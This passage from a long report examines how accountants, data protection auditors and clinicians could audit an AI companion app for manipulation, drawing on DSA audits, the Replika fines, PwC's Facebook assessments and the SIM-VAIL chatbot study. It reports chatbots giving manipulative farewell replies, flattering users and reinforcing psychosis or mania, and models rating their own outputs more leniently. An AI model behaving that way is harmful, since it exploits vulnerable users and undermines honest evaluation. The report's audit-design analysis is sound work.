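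The techniques also produced uneven results on simpler questions. Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked that users could really change what a platform's algorithm recommends to them. On YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. In two nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. On TikTok, KPMG wrote that it couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes made to the algorithm over the year to tell whether the options had worked throughout, and it gave the only negative conclusion of the four. Across the duties they examined, they found that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests tended to reach negative conclusions, while vaguer claims of success went with positive ones. They read only the public versions of the four reports, and the confidential annexes may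 contain better tests. Even so, a platform's managers could conclude from this pattern that a frank auditor is more likely to give them a negative result.

### What the auditors concluded

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 of the first audit reports and found that most opinions on the wellbeing duties in Articles 34 and 35 were "positive" or "positive with comments". The auditors mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a remedy. At least three auditors, for example, recommended a clearer policy on when to assess new features before launch, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

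KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round, published in late 2025. Some of these reports are KPMG's own. The table gives the share of opinions on three of the duties.

| Opinion | Avoid deceptive design (Article 25) | Assess systemic risks (Article 34) | Reduce those risks (Article 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | 32% | 30% |
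| Positive with comments | 30% | 45% | 43% |
| Negative | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| No conclusion | 15% | 18% | 17% |

The last two columns cover every systemic risk, including illegal content and threats to elections, so a positive opinion there is little evidence about manipulation. The first column is more relevant. Its 5% is one platform, which KPMG doesn't name. The platform's auditor objected to its infinite scroll (a feed that never ends) and its time-limited offers, so a DSA auditor can fail a platform for how its design influences people. But infinite scroll is common on large platforms, and no other platform received a negative opinion under Article 25 that year. The auditors may have had good reasons to treat the platforms differently, or they may have understood manipulation differently. Where they added comments, they often asked for more formal policies and controls.

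In the first round, about 26% of the opinions on Article 25 had been negative. KPMG attributes the fall in that share to better compliance. It could also reflect more lenient auditors or the platforms that joined in the second year, and it's impossible to distinguish these explanations from the percentages alone.

A buyer could learn almost nothing from the overall verdicts alone, since 19 of the 23 services failed. One negative finding on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. Google reported that EY found its five services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%, but all five still failed overall. An audit of the companion app would have the same problem if one clinging reply to a user's goodbye counted as much as a policy of sending such replies to everyone. Accountants use materiality to prevent this, but applying it here would first require someone to set a limit on how many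 such replies are acceptable.

### Where the auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission was investigating all four over those duties. Albert traces the practice to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. It advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases because the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen.

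That reason is partly sound, since a financial auditor who can't obtain important evidence also declines to give an opinion. But an investigation doesn't take away the evidence an auditor already has, and the auditor can usually report what that evidence shows. Albert thinks the unstated reason is liability, because a firm that approves a platform just before the Commission condemns it could face legal claims. He also cites Daniel Holznagel's argument that the legal basis for staying silent is doubtful. If auditors also stay silent during appeals, they could go years without giving an opinion on the platforms people most want to know about.

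FTI audited X and gave the only negative conclusions of the first round on Articles 34 and 35, finding that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the following year. BDO withheld its conclusions on everything the Commission was investigating. Whoever commissions an audit of the companion app could prevent this with a clause that requires the auditor to report on its own evidence even if a regulator has opened a case.

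### TikTok and the Commission

The TikTok case allows the most direct comparison between an auditor and the regulator on a question close to manipulation. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, breached the DSA (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. Isola notes that the finding rests on Articles 34 and 35, not on the Article 25 ban.

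KPMG's 2024 audit gave no conclusion on those two articles because the investigation was already under way. The comparison therefore can't show whether KPMG would have caught the problem, and the missing conclusion can't be counted as a mistake. But it did mean that the regulator had no finding from the first audit to use when it investigated addictive design.

The Commission's case is also unfinished. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November 2026 the Commission added another preliminary finding, that TikTok's main feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to make recommendations (Chan, 2026,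 *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok rejects that finding too. If the Commission confirms it, TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its annual revenue.

The Commission read TikTok's internal data and the scientific research, and interviewed experts in fields including behavioural addiction. An auditor who checks paperwork could easily have passed TikTok on some of the same points. According to Isola, TikTok's risk reports added a category for online wellbeing in 2024, along with a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission told journalists TikTok had identified some of the problems itself but hadn't analysed them properly. An auditor has to know what a proper analysis of compulsive use looks like to tell whether a company has analysed a risk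 or only named it.

The consulting firm FTI, which audited X, gave a clear opinion that X provided outside researchers with the access to public data that the law requires. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to provide that access. One contradicted opinion is too little to estimate how often DSA auditors are wrong, and because it concerned data access, it doesn't show how well they would assess manipulation. The same decision found that X's blue checks, the paid badges that look like proof of identity, broke the Article 25 ban on deceptive design. More decisions on deceptive design, in cases where an auditor had given a clear opinion, would be a fairer test. Platforms published a third round of audits in late 2026 (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services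 Act 2026 Risk Reports*), so there will be more opinions to compare with the Commission's decisions.

### What transfers to a manipulation audit

Accountants' procedures would improve most manipulation audits. If the companion app's company handed over a file of 10,000 conversations, a psychologist might start reading them, while an accountant would first ask how the company had picked them, whether deleted accounts were missing and whether the total matched the server records. Keeping working papers, as accountants do, would also let a second team recount the guilt appeals and find errors like the filtering mistake that Akbulut and colleagues corrected.

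Accountants also know how to test whether a control worked throughout a year, which matters for an app that changes every week. They would pick dates from the log of changes and check that somebody had reviewed each new version of the character before release. KPMG's trouble with TikTok's algorithm shows how much this test depends on the company keeping such a log and sharing it.

The threat of a lawsuit makes financial auditors careful and would do the same for AI auditors, but it may also have led several DSA auditors to decline to give a conclusion. Inspections would help with both careless approvals and refusals to conclude, because an inspector could ask the auditor to explain either one. The DSA has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect auditors' working papers. A regulator could start by having two outside experts re-examine one manipulation audit in ten.

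The lack of a standard is harder to make up for. Financial auditors can be strict because others write the rules they apply, and they have little practice in deciding what the rules should be. When they had to judge open-ended duties under the DSA, they mostly judged the paperwork. A codebook written before the audit, as in the previous section, would give them a firmer basis for counting manipulative replies, but it wouldn't help them decide how much lost sleep amounts to significant harm.

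The firms also lack expertise in behavioural science. *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and the non-profit AI Forensics, warned before the audit rules were final that the largest firms often lack expertise in assessing human rights. Both groups investigate platforms themselves and were asking for funding for such work, so they stood to benefit from the argument. But the Commission's use of addiction experts to examine TikTok supports a similar concern about expertise in psychology.

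The firms can reply that they would hire specialists, as they already do. An accountant who audits a pension fund brings in an actuary to estimate how long its members will live. The DSA's audit rules also allow an audit team to meet the expertise requirement jointly, though each organisation in the team must be independent. A firm could assign an experimental psychologist, a clinician and a machine learning engineer to audit the companion app within weeks, and would probably manage them better than they would manage themselves.

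An audit firm can rely on hired specialists as long as the partner who signs the opinion can tell good specialist work from bad. This is fairly easy with actuaries, who have professional exams and published standards. No comparable profession exists for manipulation, so the partner would have to judge the psychologist's experiment personally or take it on trust. The psychologist might insist on 1,090 people per group when the client wants to pay for 200. In an ordinary audit firm the partner would decide, so anyone appointing the firm should ask whether the psychologist can block the opinion.

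## Data protection auditors

Data protection auditors check how organisations collect, use and share information about people. Their work is closer to a manipulation audit than an accountant's is, because companion apps depend on what users confide, and Italy's data protection regulator has fined the makers of two such apps. But the profession is used to examining how companies handle personal data rather than how their products affect people.

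### Who does the checking

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would almost certainly require the company behind the companion app to appoint a data protection officer, because the app handles confidences about health and sex on a large scale. The officer advises the company, monitors whether it follows the law and deals with the regulator. The company pays the officer but can't dictate how they do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. It can still ignore the officer's advice, such as a warning that the character remembers too much about a user's bereavement. Because the officer is on the company's payroll, they can't be its third-party auditor, but an outside auditor should interview them early and ask which warnings the company overruled.

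Before a company uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must write a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the data, why the company needs them, the risks to people, and how the company will prevent harm. The law refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", so a conscientious company could include the risk that an AI character will use a widow's grief to keep her talking. But the company writes the assessment itself, so for an outside auditor it is evidence of what the company considered and when.

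Under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR, an accredited body can also certify, for up to three years, that a company's handling of data meets approved criteria. Certification is voluntary and doesn't reduce the company's legal responsibility. A certificate might assure a buyer that the companion app stores its chat logs properly, but it wouldn't cover what the character says to users.

Regulators have the strongest powers. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, EU regulators can carry out audits, demand any information they need and enter a company's premises. California's privacy agency also audits companies. It has an audits division with a chief auditor, and its first sector-wide audit covers gig-work platforms, according to *What is a privacy tabletop exercise?*, a page by Ketch, which sells privacy software.

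### The Replika case

Replika is a companion app that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 the Italian regulator, Garante Privacy, ordered Luka, the app's American maker, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it didn't block people who said they were minors. In June the regulator suspended the order on six conditions, including an age check, a waiting period for anyone who failed it, and a way to report inappropriate replies. Luka said in July that it had met all six.

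The regulator's later findings, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), show that this assurance was unreliable. A child who failed the age check was supposed to wait 24 hours, but could get in at once by opening a private browser window and typing a different email address, even one that didn't exist. A child who had lied about their age could later enter their real date of birth in their profile and keep chatting. The software meant to recognise minors from their messages reacted only to particular statements, such as a user saying outright that they were under 18. The regulator approved of a button for reporting inappropriate replies, but couldn't tell whether pressing it had any effect.

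Anyone with a browser could have run those tests. The regulator's legal powers were more useful for getting documents, including Luka's impact assessment. The assessment was undated and unsigned, so it can't show that Luka had considered the risks before launching the app.

The regulator announced in a press release, Garante Privacy's *AI*, that it had fined Luka €5 million. It found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks. It made no finding that Replika manipulated its users. The GDPR requires companies to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and a company whose character uses personal data to exploit someone's loneliness might well break the fairness rule. But the regulator listed breaches of lawfulness and transparency but not fairness. De Freitas and colleagues included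 Replika in their tests of how chatbots reply to farewells, and found manipulative replies from it without looking at any of the company's documents.

The regulator's notices describe Luka's appeal as pending. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled a larger fine, of €15 million, that the same regulator had imposed on OpenAI, almost entirely because of one procedural point, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Procedure could matter in the Replika case too. Luka said it had an office in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge. The Italian regulator rejected this because Luka had offered no evidence.

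A regulator can get a company to change its product even without a lasting fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training.

In July 2026 the Italian regulator also fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, only €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists a late impact assessment, gaps in the privacy notice and weak protection of minors among the reasons. These are all failings in how the company handled data and access, and an auditor could correct every one without changing a character's replies.

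### What they would add to the audit

If an auditor asks the company behind a companion app for 10,000 real conversations, they will include details of illnesses, affairs and quarrels with people who have never used the app. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health and sexuality. A psychologist who audits these conversations without help from a data protection specialist could easily break the law. The specialist can establish whether the company may lawfully share the conversations, remove details the audit doesn't need, and decide who reads the rest and when they must delete it.

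Data protection auditors also know how to trace where information goes. Suppose a tester tells the character that her sister Ottilie has just died, and three weeks later the app uses the death to get the tester to come back, by mentioning Ottilie in a notification. The auditor can follow the name through the company's systems, from the chat log to the character's memory to the software that writes notifications. That shows the rest of the team which feature to switch off in an experiment.

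Auditors can use the same skill to find out how an app might learn to manipulate. Luka told the Italian regulator that it refined Replika's language model with users' reactions to replies (such as "love" or "offensive"), their ratings of conversations as happy, neutral or sad, and snippets of chat that gave the context. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly, so a model trained on such reactions could learn to flatter, and anyone auditing Replika for sycophancy would want to know about this training early.

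However, a data protection auditor might stop there. Luka said it removed names and other identifiers from the snippets and shuffled them. Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, so if Luka's method works, the law places few further limits on the training, even though the model would still learn from the ratings. The Italian regulator has opened a separate investigation into Replika's training, which covers the risks, the kinds of data and whether Luka anonymised them.

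Data protection auditors also have experience with manipulative interfaces, because the GDPR requires consent to be free, specific and informed. In November 2026 the Italian regulator fined Meta €805 million in a case about Facebook and the photo galleries on people's Android phones. *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a single tap did not count as consent. Someone who has worked on such cases would be good at examining the companion app's sign-up screens, where a user might agree to let the character remember everything. They would have less practice with a user who agreed freely in January but can't bring herself to log off by June.

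### How PwC passed Facebook

Facebook's privacy assessments in the United States are the main warning for anyone hiring a privacy assessor. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy, ordered the company to get an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook used the accounting firm PwC. According to EPIC, a privacy group that sued the FTC to obtain the reports, PwC found in all three published assessments (2013, 2015 and 2017) that the privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance.

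During those years a Cambridge University researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, ran a survey app on Facebook. About 270,000 people used it, but it also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. The data was sold to Cambridge Analytica, a firm that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) recounts that Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015. PwC's next assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017 and still found the controls effective. The redacted public version doesn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale.

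PwC could reach that conclusion without breaking the rules of its assignment. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that Facebook and Google both chose an attestation, in which a company's managers write statements about their privacy programme and the assessor looks for evidence that the statements are true. Facebook's managers also wrote the criteria, although they could have used the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar process to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

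For example, one control in PwC's reports was that Facebook required developers to agree to its data policies before they used certain parts of its systems. An assessor could confirm this by looking at the agreement, but that check wouldn't reveal whether a developer had accepted the terms and sold the data anyway. PwC also reported that Facebook had ways to obtain users' consent before giving their private information to developers. Kogan's app had taken data from millions of people who had never opened it, so asking a few of them whether they had consented would have been a better test.

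Gray found no sign that the assessors had mapped where users' data went or checked whether users understood what they were agreeing to. She worked from heavily redacted reports, so the hidden pages may describe better tests. EPIC says that PwC relied on interviews with Facebook's staff and on observation. EPIC isn't neutral, since its complaints helped bring about the 2012 order, but it quotes the FTC's letters. In a 2015 letter, the FTC noted that PwC had left out "any independently operated affiliates" and hadn't shown how Facebook dealt with the companies it bought. The FTC raised similar concerns in 2017, then accepted written assurances from Facebook and PwC.

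The companion app could pass this kind of audit without anyone testing how it responds when a user types "goodnight". Its managers would state that they have a policy against pressuring users, that staff receive training on it and that a committee reviews complaints. The auditor would find the policy, the training slides and the committee's minutes.

### What the FTC changed

The FTC announced a new settlement with Facebook in July 2019, and the resulting order took effect the following year. FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) deals directly with most of these weaknesses:

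- The order itself lists what the privacy programme must contain, and the assessor must judge how well each part works and identify any gaps.
- No finding may rest primarily on management's statements. The assessor must name the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each finding and explain why they are enough.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor.
- If Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.
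- The assessor must keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC on request, without claiming confidentiality.

Under the fourth rule, the assessor would have heard about Cambridge Analytica soon after Facebook confirmed the sale. The first two rules would have made it much harder for the assessor to approve the controls based on an agreement that developers had clicked to accept.

The first assessor under the new order, the consulting firm Protiviti, found "substantial" shortfalls in the programme. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a 230-page report so heavily redacted that the public can't learn much about those shortfalls. In 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it accused Facebook, by then called Meta, of breaking the order. Meta (2024) responded that it had more than satisfied every requirement for the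 programme. The change from three clean assessments to a critical one suggests that the new rules helped, but Facebook had also changed assessors and was being judged on a programme only six months old.

Whoever commissions an audit of the companion app can copy most of these rules into the contract. The rule on evidence should come first. An auditor who writes "the character does not pressure users to stay" should have to list the goodbye messages they sent and the character's replies.

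### Where data protection runs out

Even with better rules of evidence, a privacy assessment would not be a manipulation audit. The character can tell a departing user that it has one more thing to say without having her name, her age or any other information about her. De Freitas and colleagues got such replies from accounts with no history. The user would still lose sleep if the company stored every message securely, obtained valid consent for each use and deleted the logs on time.

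Training in data protection doesn't teach anyone to run a randomised trial or to recognise the early signs of a manic episode. A data protection lawyer could argue that the user's goodbye is itself personal data, so the GDPR's fairness rule applies to whatever the app does with it. A regulator might one day win a case with that argument, but the lawyer would still need the codebook and the experiment described earlier to show that the reply exploited the user's judgement.

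The company could also pass a privacy audit perfectly and keep the same incentives. When the FTC settled with Facebook in 2019, Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the deal. In his dissenting statement, he argued that the violations came directly from Facebook's behavioural advertising business and that the settlement did little to change it (Chopra, 2019). The companion app earns more from longer conversations, whatever its privacy policy.

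The two kinds of audit conflict on some points. Data protection auditors generally want a company to collect less data and delete it sooner. A manipulation auditor may need six months of conversations to see whether a user is becoming dependent on the character, and may want the company to know that she is fourteen or has bipolar disorder so that the app can treat her more carefully. Deleting chats after 30 days protects her privacy but destroys most of the evidence. Someone has to resolve this conflict before the audit starts, probably by asking a group of users to agree to longer storage.

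A data protection auditor is therefore a poor choice to lead the audit but hard to do without on the team. Interviewers could usefully ask candidates to describe a case where they tested a safeguard that a company said worked and found that it didn't. Someone who has spent ten years confirming that policies exist may struggle to answer, while the officials who got past Replika's age check could do so easily.

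## Clinicians and clinical ethics committees

Clinicians are trained to recognise when a person is coming to harm, unlike accountants and data protection auditors. Hospitals also have committees that regularly deal with consent, pressure and risk. A regulator who wants the companion app audited might therefore ask for "a clinical ethics board". That phrase could refer to several bodies with different jobs, only one of which does work similar to an audit.

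### Who does what in medicine

A treating clinician, such as a psychiatrist, diagnoses and treats individual patients. Psychiatrists qualify through medical school, supervised practice and exams, and a licensing body can stop them from practising. If one of the app's users were a patient, her psychiatrist might notice that she sleeps four hours a night and ask what keeps her up. But the psychiatrist's duty is to her, and the job doesn't include finding out what the app does to its other users.

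A clinical ethics consultant advises when patients, relatives and staff disagree about care, for example when a man refuses an amputation and his doctors doubt that he understands the danger. Some consultants work alone, and others work for a hospital ethics committee, which typically includes doctors, nurses, social workers, chaplains and lawyers. Their advice usually isn't binding. In the United States, consultants can earn the HEC-C (Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified) certificate from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities. Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of recent experience in healthcare ethics, and they have to pass a multiple-choice exam. The certificate is voluntary and lasts five years.

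Consultants often have to judge whether a patient decided freely or gave in to family pressure, which is close to what a manipulation audit does. But they do this by talking to the people involved, and the exam doesn't test whether someone can design an experiment or measure how often a chatbot behaves in a certain way.

A research ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board (IRB), decides whether a study on people may go ahead. It reads the researchers' plan, weighs the risks against the likely benefits, checks the consent form, and can suspend a study that goes wrong. US rules require at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Members don't have to pass an exam. An IRB works mainly from documents the researchers wrote, so its job is more like licensing than auditing.

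A data safety monitoring board follows the results of a clinical trial while the trial is running. The trial's sponsor picks the members, usually clinicians in the relevant field and at least one statistician, for their expertise and lack of ties to the study. They have no special certificate. The board can see how each group of patients is doing, which the researchers normally can't, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor formally decides, but seldom ignores advice to stop.

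The monitoring board comes closest to an audit, since outsiders compare evidence with criteria fixed in advance. Its members also know that repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, which should worry an auditor of a fast-changing app. Testing for a difference five times during a trial, at the usual 5% level, raises the risk of at least one false alarm to about 14%, so boards demand stronger evidence at the early looks. A regulator could appoint such a board for the long trial of clinging and plain goodbyes described earlier, with a rule for stopping if users in one group start to report suicidal thoughts more often. But the board would depend on data that the researchers collected and wouldn't test the app itself.

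### The fake study

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, tested the IRB system undercover. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how its investigators made up companies, forged documents and invented a medical device, then asked commercial IRBs to approve a study of it. Two boards rejected the study and a third, Coast IRB, approved it, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The investigators did everything by email or fax and never had to speak to anyone.

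Coast closed soon afterwards. According to BioWorld, it complained that no real sponsor had ever defrauded it and that no patient in a trial it had reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. This defence has some merit, because a committee that mostly deals with honest researchers has little practice at catching dishonest ones. An auditor of the companion app can't rely on the company's honesty in the same way.

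The investigators also set up a website for a fake IRB. A real medical research company asked for its services, although the investigators had "no medical expertise whatsoever" (GAO, quoted in American Medical News, 2009). The Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that it didn't consider whether the boards named in applications were adequate, even though the law required it to.

Three boards reviewed the same fake study and reached opposite decisions, though a test this small can't show how often ethics committees disagree. A sponsor that one board turns down can try another, a practice known as IRB shopping. Since 2020, most federally funded US studies with several sites have had to rely on a single board. That saves time, but nobody finds out whether a second board would have objected.

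Ethics committees also have limited authority over technology companies. US rules on human-subjects research mainly cover federally funded research and studies of drugs and medical devices, which is partly why companies have been able to experiment on users without their consent.

### SIM-VAIL

Researchers have also used clinicians to judge AI conversations, which is closer to what an audit needs. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* and used it to audit nine chatbots. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", a pattern in which replies that would comfort most people make a particular person's condition worse. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might ask a chatbot whether her hands are clean enough. A lay reader would probably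 rate each reassuring reply as kind, but the reassurance helps only briefly, so she asks again and the habit gets stronger.

Three psychiatrists wrote 30 profiles of simulated users. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot:

- agreement with a distorted belief
- permission or help to do something risky
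- reassurance that lets the user avoid a problem
- a relationship to depend on
- agreement that the symptoms are nothing much
- admiration for an extreme state of mind.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each user in three conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. Other models then scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on 39 scales, 13 of them about mental health.

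The chatbots behaved worst with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and best with those who had OCD. Their replies became more concerning as the conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Because one Claude model had played the users and another had done the scoring, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. That is still lower than GPT-5's score, but GPT-5 was scored in the original set-up, so the two scores aren't quite comparable.

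The team also tried replacing the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one. The chatbot's later replies then stayed less concerning for at least five more exchanges, though the effect was modest. *Peer Review File* (2026) reproduces figures the team gave the journal's reviewers, in which the gap shrank from 0.68 points at the first exchange to 0.42 at the fifth.

The University of Oxford, where some of the team work, points out that these scores don't measure how often chatbots behave badly in ordinary use. The simulated users had instructions to draw out a concerning reply. The team also reached the chatbots through the programming interface (API) that developers use, so the tests left out whatever memory and safety features the consumer apps add.

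### How far the doctors agreed

To check the automated scores, the team paid 27 British and American doctors to rate 375 exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49, while ratings of the same exchange by two doctors correlated at only 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. That seems fair, but the doctors agreed too little for their judgement to be a demanding standard.

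The intraclass correlation shows how low. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the exchanges themselves, and how much from the choice of rater and from noise. Among the doctors it was 0.31, so more than two thirds of the variation came from the raters and from noise. Averaging several ratings reduces the noise. To raise the reliability from 0.31 to 0.8, a common target, the standard formula gives the number of doctors per exchange as:

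k = [0.8 × (1 − 0.31)] ÷ [0.31 × (1 − 0.8)] ≈ 8.9

An auditor would therefore need about nine such doctors to read every exchange, and few audit budgets would stretch to that.

Better-chosen clinicians might agree more. Only ten of the 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist (six were family doctors and one was an anaesthetist). Each doctor also saw one message and one reply without the rest of the conversation, although the study found that risk builds up over several exchanges. One psychiatrist, Weilnhammer, read whole conversations, and his scores matched the judge's much better, at 0.73, but he had helped to write the user profiles and choose the scales.

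*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) relied on one psychiatrist in an earlier version. After the journal's editors asked for several experts, the team added doctors and then changed "clinically informed" to "clinically validated" throughout the paper. A buyer offered a "clinically validated" audit should ask which clinicians validated it and how well they agreed with one another.

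The reviewers also prompted a useful test of the automated judges, in which four of the audited models scored their own and each other's conversations. On average, each model scored its own conversations 0.9 points lower than the other three did. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok 4 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In SIM-VAIL, a model that wasn't being audited produced the main conversation scores, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the audited models, scored the single exchanges.

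Microsoft, where the senior author works, ran the doctors' ratings as part of its product development, so they didn't count as research on human subjects. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

### OpenAI's clinicians

AI companies also hire clinicians to improve their products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced that more than 170 mental health experts had helped the company change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI reported that replies that fell short of its guidelines had dropped by 65% to 80%. In tests on psychosis, the share of replies that met the guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

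Part of that improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly. Because a chatbot's replies vary, the old model would probably have passed some of these tests on a second try.

The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reported that the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They belonged to OpenAI's own network of nearly 300 clinicians and were helping to improve the product, so they were consultants rather than third-party auditors. OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing the figure, since many companies that advertise expert review don't say how often the experts agreed.

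OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that only becomes clear over time. OpenAI limits them to self-harm and harm to others, so they don't cover a user who is slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot. Outsiders have begun to check this kind of work too. The research group Transluce, for example, has run its own mental health evaluation.

### What 75% agreement is worth

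Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 conversations from the companion app. Each flags 200 as manipulative, and they reach the same verdict on 750, or 75%, which is within OpenAI's range.

| | Second clinician flags it | Second clinician doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First clinician flags it** | 75 | 125 |
| **First clinician doesn't** | 125 | 675 |

Two people flagging conversations at random would also agree quite often. If each flags 20%, both will flag the same conversation 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both will pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance alone produces 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the clinicians covered:

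κ = (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.07 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.22

These verdicts are a weak basis for an audit because the second clinician confirms only 75 of the first one's 200 flags. If the auditor counts a conversation as manipulative only when both clinicians flag it, the rate is 7.5%. If one flag is enough, it is 32.5%. The company would quote the lower rate and its critics the higher one, and reading another 10,000 conversations wouldn't settle which to use.

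The percentage of agreement alone can't show this problem. If each clinician had flagged half of the conversations, the same 75% would give a kappa of 0.5. If each had flagged only 2%, they could agree on 97% of conversations and still have a kappa of about 0.23. OpenAI's figure could therefore reflect fairly good or quite poor agreement, depending on how often its clinicians flagged a reply. An auditor should publish all four numbers in the table, along with the rule for settling disagreements.

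Even careful clinicians can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers pointed out that emotional validation, and telling people that their experiences are more common than they think, are foundations of good therapy for psychosis. The same comforting sentence might help one patient and reinforce another's delusion, and a clinician who sees only the sentence has to guess which. The readers in De Freitas and colleagues' study agreed far more closely because their task was narrow. An auditor would probably get more useful answers from clinicians by asking "Does this reply discourage the user from seeing a friend?" than "How harmful is it?"

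### Turning experts into software

Clinicians can't read a million conversations, even if they agree with one another. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a way to build an automated judge from expert ratings. They interview senior experts about real AI replies, asking what the experts notice and what would change their minds, and turn the answers into written standards. Other experts independently apply the standards to a set of replies, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. Engineers then adjust the automated judge until it reproduces the agreed verdicts, and test it on replies they had held back.

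The team measures whether the experts agree with each other before it measures whether the software agrees with them. It requires the experts to reach at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The two clinicians in the example above would fall far short, and the auditor would have to rewrite the codebook.

The team tested the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts judged whether the answers were politically neutral, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.72, with a margin of error from 0.60 to 0.83 that extends below the team's own minimum. Their alpha was only 0.65 when they judged which way the biased answers leaned. The automated judge had an F1 score of 0.86 for neutrality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where false alarms and missed cases lower the score.

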